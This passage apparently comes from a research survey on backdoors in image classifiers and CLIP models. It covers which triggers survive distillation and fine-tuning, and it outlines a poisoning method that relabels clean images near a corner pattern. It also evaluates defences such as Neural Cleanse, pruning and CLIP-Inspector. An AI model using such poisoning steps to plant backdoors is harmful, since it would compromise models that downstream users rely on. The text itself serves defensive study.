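A conventionally trained patch did much worse in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. On ImageNet, its success rate fell from 99.1% in a ResNet-50 teacher to 0.11% in a ResNet-18 student, which is about chance for 1,000 classes. The teacher's high learning rate may be one reason, but the two papers also differ in datasets and poisoning rates.

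The same researchers then made a corner patch that did survive. They searched clean pictures for a common 4 × 4 pattern in the bottom right corner and relabelled the 5% of pictures closest to it, without changing any pixels. At test time, they pasted the pattern onto other pictures. This trigger worked on 99.95% of pictures in the teacher and 96.2% in the student, but the backdoor lowered the teacher's clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

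Both triggers were small patches, so shape alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor passes to a student. Ordinary pictures already contained something close to the second trigger, so the student could learn the attacker's rule from clean data.

A backdoor that survives distillation may not survive fine-tuning. When the same researchers fine-tuned the ResNet-50 teacher on 1% of the data with its classes unchanged, the natural patch's success rate fell to 35.2%. In *BackWeak*, a repair method that begins with clean fine-tuning cut the computed trigger's success rate in a ResNet-34 teacher from almost 100% to 5.8%, about the same as on a clean teacher. The repair also lowered the teacher's clean accuracy from 88.0% to 70.7%.

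### Finding and repairing these backdoors

Jin and colleagues found that several general defences worked poorly against their attack. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned ResNet-50 students and identified the wrong target classes for it. This is unsurprising because Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small trigger mask, and their trigger covers the whole picture.

Pruning a fine-tuned student lowered the attack's success rate from 87% to 20% but cut clean accuracy to 62%. Further clean fine-tuning restored the accuracy but also raised the success rate to 48%. An attack success rate measured right after a repair can therefore understate the risk if the user plans to train the model again.

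A more specialised tool did much better. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, deal with a company that pays someone else to adapt CLIP to its task. The provider leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged and hides the backdoor in a small added network that generates the prompts. To check the finished model, the defender takes about 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. For each possible target class c, the tool searches for a faint pattern δ that maximises the average of

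score of c on x + δ − highest score of any other class on x + δ

No colour value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The tool then looks for a class whose pattern is both unusually successful and unusually easy to find. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't assume that the trigger is small.

Jindal and colleagues correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. To repair a model, they stamped the recovered pattern on correctly labeled pictures and fine-tuned the model on them. This brought the attack's success rate below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The search covered 50 candidate classes that always included the real target, so a defender with a longer or incomplete list may do worse.

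Jin and colleagues adapted the tool to CLIP models that users had fully fine-tuned on aerial photographs. It flagged all five backdoored models, and the repair lowered the real trigger's success rate to 2.15%, about the share of photographs that a clean model would call parking lots. Clean accuracy after the repair was 95.1%. They don't report a false-alarm rate here. They consider the tool a defence for CLIP only, so it doesn't help a user with a ResNet-50 student.
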